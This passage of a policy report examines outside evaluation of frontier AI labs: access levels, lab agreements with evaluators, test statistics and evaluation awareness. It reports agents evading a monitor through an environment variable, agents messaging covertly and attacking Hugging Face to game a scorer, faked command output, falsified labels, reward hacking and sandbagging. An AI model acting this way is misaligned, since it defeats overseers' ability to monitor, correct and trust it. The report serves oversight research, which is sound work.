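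Internal documents and conversations with staff let an evaluator study the company itself. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The employee found that an agent could change one environment variable, a setting that a program reads when it runs, to make its traffic look as if it didn't come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and the monitor would then ignore it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, and tests of the model alone would not have found it.

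Evaluators can do some of this work without being based at the laboratory. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic in 2025, the company supplied existing internal documents, answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees. A laboratory has less control over what employees say than over which files it shares, because an employee may mention an unrelated secret or a worry they have never raised with management.

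A laboratory doesn't have to grant levels of access in order. If it worries more about exposing its designs than its files, it can share documents and withhold activations, or do the reverse. But one kind of access cannot fully replace another. For example, an evaluator who can only prompt the model would probably miss a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour), even with access to the whole training set.

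### Time, volume and the choice of questions

The European Union's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act, treats 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. Anthropic gave the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a week. Longer tests need more supervision and can delay a release, and a model may change so much in 20 days that the results describe an outdated version. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company could partly make up for a short evaluation by giving deeper technical access, such as log-probabilities, which let evaluators get firm results from fewer runs. Extra documents would help less, because evaluators would not have time to read them.

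Evaluators also need enough queries. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices to investigate. They planned to stay two days but stayed six, as OpenAI agreed to extra visits. They could ask staff how the company had put together its data, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts. But they couldn't query the model involved, so they could read what the agents had done but not test whether the agents would do it again. The investigators also had too much material for so few people, and they handed much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

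An evaluator's freedom to choose what to test is harder to measure than days or tokens. OpenAI describes its outside laboratory work as open-ended testing in which each team applies its own methods. In September 2026, however, it published four areas that it wants assessors to examine (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test*). They include its safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is managing an activity's risks adequately, and its safeguards, which assessors would test with grey-box access. The areas are sensible, and OpenAI invites assessors to challenge its assumptions. Still, an evaluator that can choose its methods but not its subject is unlikely to find a problem the company hasn't thought of.

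### Two grading systems

The term "deep access" doesn't specify which of these things an evaluator received. In January 2026, two groups of researchers proposed scales to make such descriptions more precise.

Charnock and colleagues define levels of access for evaluators. The lowest, AL1, covers black-box access, including checkpoints, the chain of thought and a version without refusals, along with basic facts about the training data and at least 20 business days to work. They consider it suitable for minor updates and low-risk models. AL2 adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, the safety filters' responses and a detailed account of how the company runs its own tests, and would suit a model much more capable than the last. AL3 adds activations and gradients, a detailed breakdown of the training data and the company's full internal test reports. They would reserve it mainly for cases where a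 release depends on the result, or where new tools make such access safe.

They match these levels to three phrases in the European code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. The match is imperfect. AL1 is supposed to describe accepted practice, yet the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had far fewer than its 20 days. The precedents for AL2 come from separate arrangements over several years, so perhaps no evaluator has ever had everything AL2 includes at once. The precedents still support the claim that AL2 is achievable, since companies have already taken most of the individual risks.

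*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) grades how much confidence an audit can support, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. At higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole organisation, including its computing and decision-making. At the top level, AAL-4, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. The best audits in January 2026 reached AAL-1, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a starting point for all frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon, and say that nobody yet knows how to carry out an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit.

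The two scales can rate the same test very differently. Suppose a company lets an evaluator read a model's activations but never proves that this is the model its own staff use. The evaluator's access would reach AL3, but its conclusions about the company would deserve little confidence. The assurance scale is therefore the better guide for the public, while the access scale is more useful for negotiating a contract. Both papers favour more access, and the second has contributors from METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would benefit from it.

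### The agreements of 2026

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* resulted from a procedure METR designed to assess companies instead of individual models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their internal models and answered a long questionnaire about what those models could do and how staff used and monitored them. Any company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved what METR could disclose. That probably helped persuade four competitors to take part, but it also means the public would not have known if a fifth had withdrawn.

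Anthropic went further in October, and six METR employees now work in its offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised "ongoing access" with permissions comparable to those of the company's own risk assessors. SecureBio and Accenture also evaluate Anthropic but get less access than METR. Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

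OpenAI divided its November programme by subject. The table compares the terms. It draws on METR's and Transluce's own accounts and, for much of the rest, on passages from OpenAI and Apollo quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Arrangement | People and time | Models | Records and staff | Limits and further requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | February 16 to March 16 | Most capable internal models, with raw chain of thought | Questionnaire answers, non-public information on AI use and monitoring | Companies could withdraw silently before approving disclosures |
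| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing from October | Internal AI tools | Permissions promised to match those of internal risk assessors | Anthropic grants the access voluntarily; other evaluators get less |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints | Relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems, approved staff | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with other staff |
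| METR at OpenAI | First phase covers one training run | Checkpoints from that run | Transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful, at least one of them internal only, with raw chain of thought | Selected alignment tests, many transcripts, safety-case documents | OpenAI decides on requests; Transluce will report refusals |
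| Goodfire at OpenAI | Embedded interpretability researchers | Model internals | Work on monitoring and debugging training runs | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

METR's agreement with OpenAI covers the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. METR can look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed, and design experiments to draw out more of it. The two have also provisionally agreed on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitors. METR has a good deal of freedom to study the chosen run, but will learn much less about how typical that run is.

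Apollo will examine four of OpenAI's claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests cannot provoke them to do so, that they haven't tried it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Apollo needs training records as well as a model to test the first claim. The fourth claim is important for the others because a model that could conceal its reasoning might pass the tests and escape notice during internal use.

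Goodfire's researchers will study model internals, the closest in the group to white-box access. They will publish some findings, but they work mainly for OpenAI's own safety researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI industry, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. His comparison is reasonable, though a company may well find it easier to show its most sensitive material to someone who is there to help fix it.

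Transluce has the clearest published rule for requesting more access. Its staff can ask during the pilot, and OpenAI decides. If Transluce disagrees with the decision, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The six-week pilot could end before a dispute is settled, so Transluce's main leverage is its right to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

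### Did OpenAI provide employee-like access?

Altman promised this access on September 12, shortly after Anthropic made a similar commitment. Charnock and colleagues offer a reasonable definition, under which evaluators would get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. Evaluators would also get anything else they asked for unless the developer gave them a specific reason for refusing.

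OpenAI's November programme falls short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of them could read the company's internal Slack messages. Even so, Transluce expects to see internal information that outside evaluators have generally lacked.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims under review.

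Her defence is fair on the technical material. Apollo and METR will work with unreleased checkpoints and training records, which is far more than most evaluators saw a year earlier. Large companies also keep ordinary employees out of sensitive projects unless they need access, so a narrow scope alone would not break Altman's promise.

The restrictions on conversation are harder to defend. An employee can ask a colleague an awkward question without telling management first, but when someone outside the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to bring in OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. The people this deters probably have something critical to say. The lack of an agreed standard does not explain this rule either, because Anthropic had announced employee-like access for METR a month earlier, and evaluators had published their own minimum conditions in September.

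Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's September commitment. He notes that OpenAI didn't mention that commitment and presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord requires much less, and OpenAI has plausibly met it, but the company has not yet given anyone employee-like access. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, on broader and deeper terms that they have yet to settle.

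### Why laboratories refuse

Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The commercial concern also applies to what evaluators learn. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company kept details out of the public report because it said they could "accelerate other AI developers".

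This worry is more serious when evaluators work for several companies. METR has staff inside Anthropic and is also examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Even if nobody copies a file, an evaluator who has seen how one company solves a problem can hardly forget it when visiting a rival. But the same experience makes these evaluators better at their job. A laboratory's own researchers can also often leave for a competitor. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators might be a smaller risk than employees in some respects if strict cooling-off periods temporarily barred them from taking jobs at rival developers.

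Security is a stronger reason for caution, at least when evaluators work remotely. Evaluators are small organisations, and a laboratory that gives them passwords to an unreleased model depends on their defences as well as its own. METR disclosed two incidents in 2026. Attackers stole one of its keys for public models and later systematically probed its publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but the theft of a key to a powerful model without safeguards would have been much more serious.

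Privacy matters most for internal messages. A Slack channel about safety may also contain personal details and plans for unrelated products, so someone has to review it before an outsider can read it. That is a reason to limit access to selected channels, but not to refuse it entirely. Employees may also move sensitive conversations elsewhere once they know evaluators are reading.

Companies also have legal worries. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on the incident. A laboratory could fear that an evaluator's notes would likewise be disclosed in a lawsuit. Contracts can require the evaluator to warn the company of any legal demand for the notes and to seek confidential treatment, but they cannot override a court order. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers must bear much of this risk, because an assessment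 that could never embarrass a company would give the public little assurance.

### Protecting secrets on both sides

Evaluators also have secrets, mainly their private test questions. A good arrangement would hide the model from the evaluator and the test from the developer, and still produce a result both can trust.

The simplest method, structured access, keeps the model on the developer's servers and lets the evaluator use selected tools through an interface. For example, the interface could show how strongly an internal signal responds to a prompt without handing over the weights. This protects the developer quite well but does less for the evaluator, whose queries still pass through the developer's machines.

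A secure enclave could protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's test. It is a sealed-off area of a processor that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The developer would load the model and the evaluator would load the test, each in encrypted form. Both parties could check which program was running, and only the agreed results would leave the enclave. Enclaves are not yet efficient enough for very large computations, and everyone involved must be online at the same time.

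Zero-knowledge proofs let a developer prove mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing the data behind it. A developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of a model's weights and later prove that the model with that fingerprint earned a certain score. This would rule out a false score, but the developer would still have to show that the fingerprinted model was the one it used. These proofs currently require too much computation for routine use on frontier models.

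Other industries rely more on secure rooms and access rules to protect confidential material. Inspectors from the European Central Bank work in lockable offices at the banks they examine and have read-only access to the relevant systems. In some American patent cases, experts read the other side's source code on secured computers and may not take copies away, and every visit is logged. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar controls for AI, including accounts that expire automatically and records of every file an evaluator opens.

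Brundage and colleagues propose restricting the most sensitive information to part of the audit team, who would work on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest that AI systems could summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share directly. Auditors would then have to trust the summariser, which is harder to justify if the company built it and the audit is about whether the company's models deceive people.

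Working on site lets a laboratory offer deeper access with less risk, since no password or file has to leave the building. But the evaluator then works on equipment that the laboratory controls. Developers could log the evaluator's activity to catch leaks, but they might also learn from the logs which problems the evaluator is pursuing before it has finished. An agreement could let security staff watch for misuse while keeping the logs from the teams under assessment. It would also need to protect private conversations with employees, which no enclave or cryptographic proof can do.

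## What a short or limited test can show

Testing can prove that a model sometimes misbehaves, but it cannot rule out misbehaviour, however many runs are clean. Britain's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, a simulated hacking exercise in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise, such as offering harmful code to open-source projects under invented identities. One such run would have been enough to refute a claim that Astra always stays within its assigned task. If all 499 runs had been clean, the institute could have concluded only that this behaviour was rare in this exercise.

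A laboratory preparing a release hopes for the clean result, and short tests weaken that kind of evidence most.

Failed tests also need interpretation. The forum post *The limits of black box evaluations* argues that even a positive result from prompting a model rests on assumptions about how the model works. In the institute's exercise, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake, the 60 runs reveal much less about what it would do to real ones. The institute is running further experiments to find out whether this is the case. Even so, OpenAI now has a specific behaviour to explain, which it would not have had if the test had found no failures.

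### How much a clean result rules out

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p each time an evaluator runs a test, and that the runs are independent. The probability that n runs all come out clean is

P(no failures) = (1 − p)^n

If p is large, a long series of clean runs is very unlikely. The usual convention is to reject any value of p that would produce such a series less than 5% of the time. Setting the probability equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible, known as the 95% upper bound:

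p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so 0.05^(1/n) is about e^(−3/n), which for large n is close to 1 − 3/n. The bound is therefore roughly 3/n.

If a model completes 300 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. The true rate could still be zero, but a model that failed more than 1% of the time would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 300. Halving the bound takes twice as many clean runs.

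Whether 1% is low enough depends on how widely a company uses the model. In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on the hacking tasks that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A 1% failure rate among 30,000 agents would mean 300 failures.

Now suppose that in 45% of the 300 runs, the model wrote that it was being tested. It may have behaved better in those runs than it usually would, so a cautious evaluator might discard them. That leaves 165 runs and raises the bound to about 1.8%. Getting back to 1% would take about 545 runs in total. This is a minor problem, since a computer can repeat most tests cheaply. The bigger problems come from the assumptions behind the formula.

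### Where real tests depart from the formula

Repeated runs of one scenario are often far from independent. Suppose an evaluator writes six scenarios and runs each 50 times. If the model's behaviour depends mostly on the scenario, the extra runs mostly repeat the same six observations. In the extreme case, the model always misbehaves in some scenarios and never in others, so only the number of scenarios matters. If the model then behaved well in all six, and they were chosen at random, the evaluator could conclude with 95% confidence only that it misbehaves in fewer than about 39% of scenarios.

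Evaluators also write the scenarios they can think of rather than choosing them at random, and small differences between scenarios can matter a great deal, as OpenAI's tests of Astra show. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI took very difficult tasks from ExploitGym, an academic benchmark of hacking problems, and planted a tempting target in nearby infrastructure that the model was not supposed to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI warned that the test covered only two planted services and was limited evidence about other tasks.

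The AI Security Institute's exercise confirmed that warning. Its scenario was also a difficult hacking challenge, but Astra went out of bounds in 12% of runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, the rate fell to 2 in 500. The same model had failure rates of 0%, 0.4% and 12% in three fairly similar settings. Thousands more runs of OpenAI's test would have tightened the bound without revealing the behaviour the institute found.

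The formula also assumes that evaluators notice every failure. If they notice only a fraction s, the bound becomes

p_max = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / s

If testers miss half the failures, 300 apparently clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of 2%. Nobody knows what share of a frontier model's failures testers catch, and that share may be falling. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than earlier models to reveal misbehaviour in its chain of thought. When told that a monitor would read its reasoning, Astra sometimes wrote much less, which occasionally let it evade the monitor.

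Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that covert harmful behaviour increases when researchers remove this awareness and decreases when they add it. Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which sells tests for such behaviour, but laboratories have published similar evidence about their own models. Evaluation awareness therefore makes models look better than they are, and repeating the same test cannot correct this bias.

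The size of the error varies from test to test. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from inside the company, generating new final responses from Astra and Sol. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra, a fall of 53%. Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had expressed it, the fall was about 57%. Written awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's improvement on these tasks, though both models may have recognised some tests without writing it down. The realistic tasks probably helped limit the error, but outside evaluators rarely have thousands of a company's internal coding sessions to replay.

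### Budgets, tools and false successes

Tests of ability have a similar weakness, because a low score may reflect only poor elicitation. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls avoidable under-elicitation a measurement failure.

When the AI Security Institute raised the token budget for a simulated network attack from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. Even the highest score was therefore only a lower bound on the model's ability, and an evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens would have missed much of it. In METR's tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, by contrast, performance levelled off at around 5 million tokens. An evaluator can find out whether a larger budget would improve the scores only by raising it until they stop improving, and a company can prevent this by limiting the evaluator's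 tokens.

A low success rate can also be misleading because attackers can often tell at once whether an attempt worked, so they can keep trying until one does. If an attack works 2% of the time and each attempt costs $50, a success costs $2,500 on average, which many criminals could afford. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate.

Test results also depend on the scaffold. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated networks when its scaffold used compaction, which preserves the important information from a long session as the model's working memory fills up. An outside team using a simpler scaffold would have underestimated the model. OpenAI now advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models and asks them to run at least a baseline test in Codex. This saves a small team time on trial and error, but it also means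 that the team's estimate of how dangerous a model is depends partly on advice from the company that wants to release it.

A test can also overestimate what a model can do. METR's first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, and excluding those successes cut the estimate to about 6 hours. More computing would not have revealed this, because the model could have cheated on more tasks. Someone had to examine what it had done, which is easy to skip when a launch is a few days away.

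The budget for a safeguard test should match the attacker's. Expert testers at the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, an attack that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex to build a tool that inserted the attack into each step of a longer session. A team with less time might have stopped after a few successful prompts and underestimated how much harm the flaw allowed. OpenAI also warns that testers with an unrealistically large budget can make a flaw look more serious than it is.

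Most outside evaluators would struggle to meet these standards in a week. The standards also apply mainly to tests of abilities and safeguards. The playbook leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, and one of its examples shows why this is difficult. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 reason to believe that high scores might lead its developers to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered almost every question correctly, so it did not appear to be sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. But in 52% of these runs it showed signs of recognising that its alignment was being tested, compared with none in the control condition. It may have answered correctly because it was honest or because it realised what Apollo was looking for.

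### Three days with GPT-6 Astra

Apollo faced the same problem with Astra four months later. It had just three days to test a near-final version, and could see the model's chain of thought for only two of them. It used six simulated environments designed to reveal strategic deception or sabotage.

In one environment, Astra worked as a researcher studying the welfare of AI models and had to label data. It falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol had falsified them in 36 of 100 runs. In Apollo's 20,000 control runs, the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, and Astra falsified nothing. When Apollo asked follow-up questions after some of the falsified runs, Astra repeated false claims to a human or held back corrections.

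Apollo found 17 failures in 10,000 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.10% to 0.27%. That is very precise for a safety test. At the same failure rate, the controls would have produced about 34 false labels, so the prompt about harm clearly changed Astra's behaviour.

Even so, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment or misalignment, because the testing window was short and the model showed high evaluation awareness. In 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote that it was being evaluated, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra did so in 50.6% of samples. Apollo had no access to Sol's chain of thought, so it couldn't check whether Sol had behaved worse partly because it noticed the test less often.

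Discarding the runs in which Astra wrote that it recognised the test would not change the result much. If these made up half of the 10,000 runs and all 17 failures came from the other half, the failure rate would be only 0.34%, about a hundredth of Sol's. A more serious problem is that Astra may have recognised many of the remaining tests without writing it down. Apollo would then have needed new scenarios that Astra could not recognise, but it had only three days.

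The failure rate fell by a factor of about 200, which is good evidence that Astra falsifies data less than Sol in this task, but weak evidence about how Astra behaves elsewhere. The AI Security Institute's finding, published in the same system card, suggests that Apollo was right to draw a cautious conclusion.

Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists the firm's assessments since 2024, and their conclusions have become harder to use as reassurance. In late 2025, Apollo judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2 unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm through scheming, whatever their inclinations. By February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex was outperforming humans on Apollo's tests of sabotaging AI research, and in October Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon came close to the maximum score. Once a model has the ability, an evaluator has to judge whether it would use it, and that is harder to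 judge when the model recognizes that it is being tested. Argon misbehaved much less than its predecessors, but when asked whether it was in an evaluation, it wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought", so Apollo reduced its confidence in the result.

### Why Apollo declined to assess Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its preliminary testing had found no egregious misalignment, according to a statement quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* (2026). But the model recognised tests too often for Apollo to get meaningful results, according to the forum post *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, which criticises Anthropic for treating this as a minor procedural matter.

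Apollo's refusal was probably more useful to the public than a brief report would have been, because many readers would have taken "no egregious misalignment" as approval, even with a warning attached. But the refusal had no practical consequence, since Anthropic does not need an outside assessment to release a model.

Anthropic could investigate the problem in a way that Apollo could not. Its researchers recorded the model's activations while it read pairs of prompts, one suggesting a test and the other not. The difference between the activations gave them an internal signal associated with being tested, which they could suppress while the model worked. They derived four such signals and compared them with random ones, in case any interference at all would change the model's behaviour.

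Suppressing one of the signals moderately increased misbehaviour, mostly cooperation with harmful requests. The rate was then higher than that of the previous model, Opus 4.5, under normal conditions. Rates of blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes stayed near zero. Anthropic suggests that the model might cooperate with misuse more often in real use than in tests, or that suspecting a test might be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would be equally suspicious of real users.

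The near-zero rates are also less reassuring than they seem. Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into text to look for unstated awareness of being tested. In the blackmail test, the tool found this awareness very often, and fairly often even after researchers had suppressed the signal. An evaluator who discards only the runs in which a model mentions a test will therefore keep many in which the model noticed one. The 1.8% bound in the earlier example would be too optimistic for the same reason.

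Anthropic also looked for sandbagging by comparing versions of the model on about 200 dangerous-capability tasks. A sharp drop in a later version's score could mean that the model had learned to hide an ability. Scores dropped on eight tasks. Anthropic found ordinary causes for six of the drops, such as refusals, and thought the other two were probably harmless variation. It acknowledged that the check could miss subtle sandbagging if the model never mentioned it.

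An outsider with one checkpoint and no view of its activations can do neither experiment. Apollo Research (2026) has argued for white-box access for this reason. An outsider can review the company's own work with less access. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6, and its main disagreement was about how sensitive the alignment tests were. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the tests. It also pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

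### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, the investigators had to explain a failure that had already happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee under contract to METR spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they collaborated, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the nature of the benchmark contributed.

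The investigators learned that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which the company had intended to keep isolated, found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

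Extra time changed the report considerably. For the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method likely to miss agents that took part in less obvious ways. For the third visit, OpenAI searched instead for any agent that had used the main message board, which produced 1,196 transcripts. The team could then pick 100 messages at random and check whether it had the transcripts of the agents that wrote them, which gave it some evidence that little was missing.

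On the third visit, the investigators also corrected a mistake. They had assumed that "PHASEONE", a term that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. If the team had published after the two days originally planned, its account of who coordinated the agents would have been wrong.

The team eventually reviewed roughly 1,300 transcripts, which were often many millions of tokens long. Even at only one million tokens each, a person reading at an ordinary speed would need about 30 working years to read them all. AI agents did much of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of free model access from OpenAI.

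METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had faked the output of a command, so that the record showed something that never happened. All the examples were small experiments. But METR knew that its automated search had missed some cases, and better fakes would be harder to find. It therefore could not rule out more serious tampering, and was much more confident that tampering had occurred than that it had stayed small.

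The agreed questions left out other important subjects, so the team did not investigate whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise the company's systems after the investigation's period ended on July 13. The team could not query the main model, which OpenAI said was off limits to its own researchers too.

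*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes this six-day investigation as the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Six days was enough time to establish what most of the agents did, but not whether other companies' training might produce the same behaviour. METR has acknowledged that a full investigation, including the causes, could take weeks or months (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

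### When access becomes evidence

Apollo Research argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The timing supports this, since most of the agents came from an internal model and the unauthorised message boards predated the attack by about two months.

But Apollo's claim is a little too strong. Of the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI supplied for the third visit, 122 came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol was released that same week, and Apollo had tested it beforehand without finding evidence of substantially higher risk than in earlier models. OpenAI's later experiment with planted targets showed that Sol would readily attack infrastructure outside its task. Someone could have run that experiment on the final version of Sol before its release, but nobody had thought of it. Earlier access would have helped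 evaluators with the internal model, but for Sol they also lacked the right test.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes the complementary point in its title. The American think tank published it in late September, soon after the laboratories promised embedded access, and asked how to make the results useful. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) borrows a simple test from laboratory biology, which is that a reader of any evaluation should ask what the researchers measured and what claims that measurement supports. A reader told only that six evaluators had access to training records could not answer either question.

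The two arguments are compatible, and Apollo Research accepts much of the second. It warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators have too few resources or if companies ignore their findings. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, likewise says that outside evaluators currently lack both the time and the access for rigorous testing. However, evaluators can have one without the other. METR's team saw records that no outsider had seen before but could not investigate the causes, while the AI Security Institute made the most worrying discovery about Astra using a well-designed simulation and the model's chain of thought.

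More access is therefore most valuable when a claim cannot be tested without it. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) includes one such claim, that a developer's models never tried to subvert the developer during internal use. No experiment on a finished model can establish that, because the evidence is in the developer's logs.

The table lists the minimum an evaluator would need for each kind of claim. The entries on ability and safeguards mostly follow OpenAI's playbook, and the others are estimates based on the three cases and Apollo's plans.

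| Claim | Least access | Least effort |
|---|---|---|
| The model can misbehave, or its safeguards have a gap | Public interface | One failure that others can reproduce, and a check that the test itself did not cause it |
| The model can do at least this much | A version without refusals, and full transcripts | Enough review to exclude successes that came from cheating |
| One model is more capable than another | The same access to both | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared set of scaffolds |
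| The model cannot do this | Chain of thought and earlier checkpoints; fine-tuning if customers can retrain the model | The best available tools, a budget raised until scores level off, and checks for sandbagging |
| The safeguards withstand expert attackers | The full set of safeguards that customers will face | Attackers with realistic skill, tools, time and money |
| The model misbehaves in under 1% of runs of one scenario | Chain of thought | 300 clean, independent runs, or about 545 if it recognises 45% of them as tests |
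| The model has no general tendency to subvert its developers | Activations, checkpoints and training records | Many unfamiliar scenarios over several months; nobody yet knows how many are enough |
| The model has not tried to subvert them during internal use | Logs, monitoring records and staff | Months of work; Apollo has assigned six people for four months to this and three related questions |
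| This is what happened in an incident | Transcripts and the staff who collected them | For Hugging Face, three people working for six days with heavy use of AI agents |
| This is why it happened, and the fix will work | Training records and the model itself | Weeks or months |

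## Experiments on how much access an audit needs

Evaluators and laboratories mostly argue about access in general terms. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. One of them, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn, has a professional interest in getting it. Cen and Alur (2024) described black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. They noted that auditors can easily repeat queries, that the answers show how a system would behave in practice, and that this access is less risky than deeper kinds. They left open when an auditor needs more.

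Most outside evaluations are still black-box, according to Brundage and colleagues. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues published three sets of experiments testing whether extra queries can make up for missing access. If they can, evaluators could do much of their work with the access laboratories already give them.

### Access, queries and computing

The researchers represent an audit as a detector, a small neural network that takes in information from a model and answers a question about it. They train the detector on examples with known answers and vary three resources. Access (ℓ) runs from the model's final output through its log-probabilities to its internal layers. Data (n) is the number of queries. Compute (p) is the number of parameters in the detector. They train detectors for every combination, test them on new examples, and record the best quality reached, P(ℓ, n, p).

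An auditor can replace access with queries if two combinations perform equally well:

P(ℓ₁, n₁, p) = P(ℓ₂, n₂, p)

If ℓ₁ is the lower level of access, n₁/n₂ is the factor by which n must increase to make up for not having the higher one. A level curve on a graph joins all the equally good combinations of resources. Where the curve runs parallel to the axis for one resource, more of that resource adds nothing.

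A researcher needs every level of access and the true answers to draw these curves, so an outsider cannot draw them for a closed model without the laboratory's help. The curves show only what these particular detectors achieved, and a better method might get more from the same information. "Computing" here also excludes the tokens spent on running the model, which made a large difference in the British institute's hacking tests.

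### Fairness gaps

A fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

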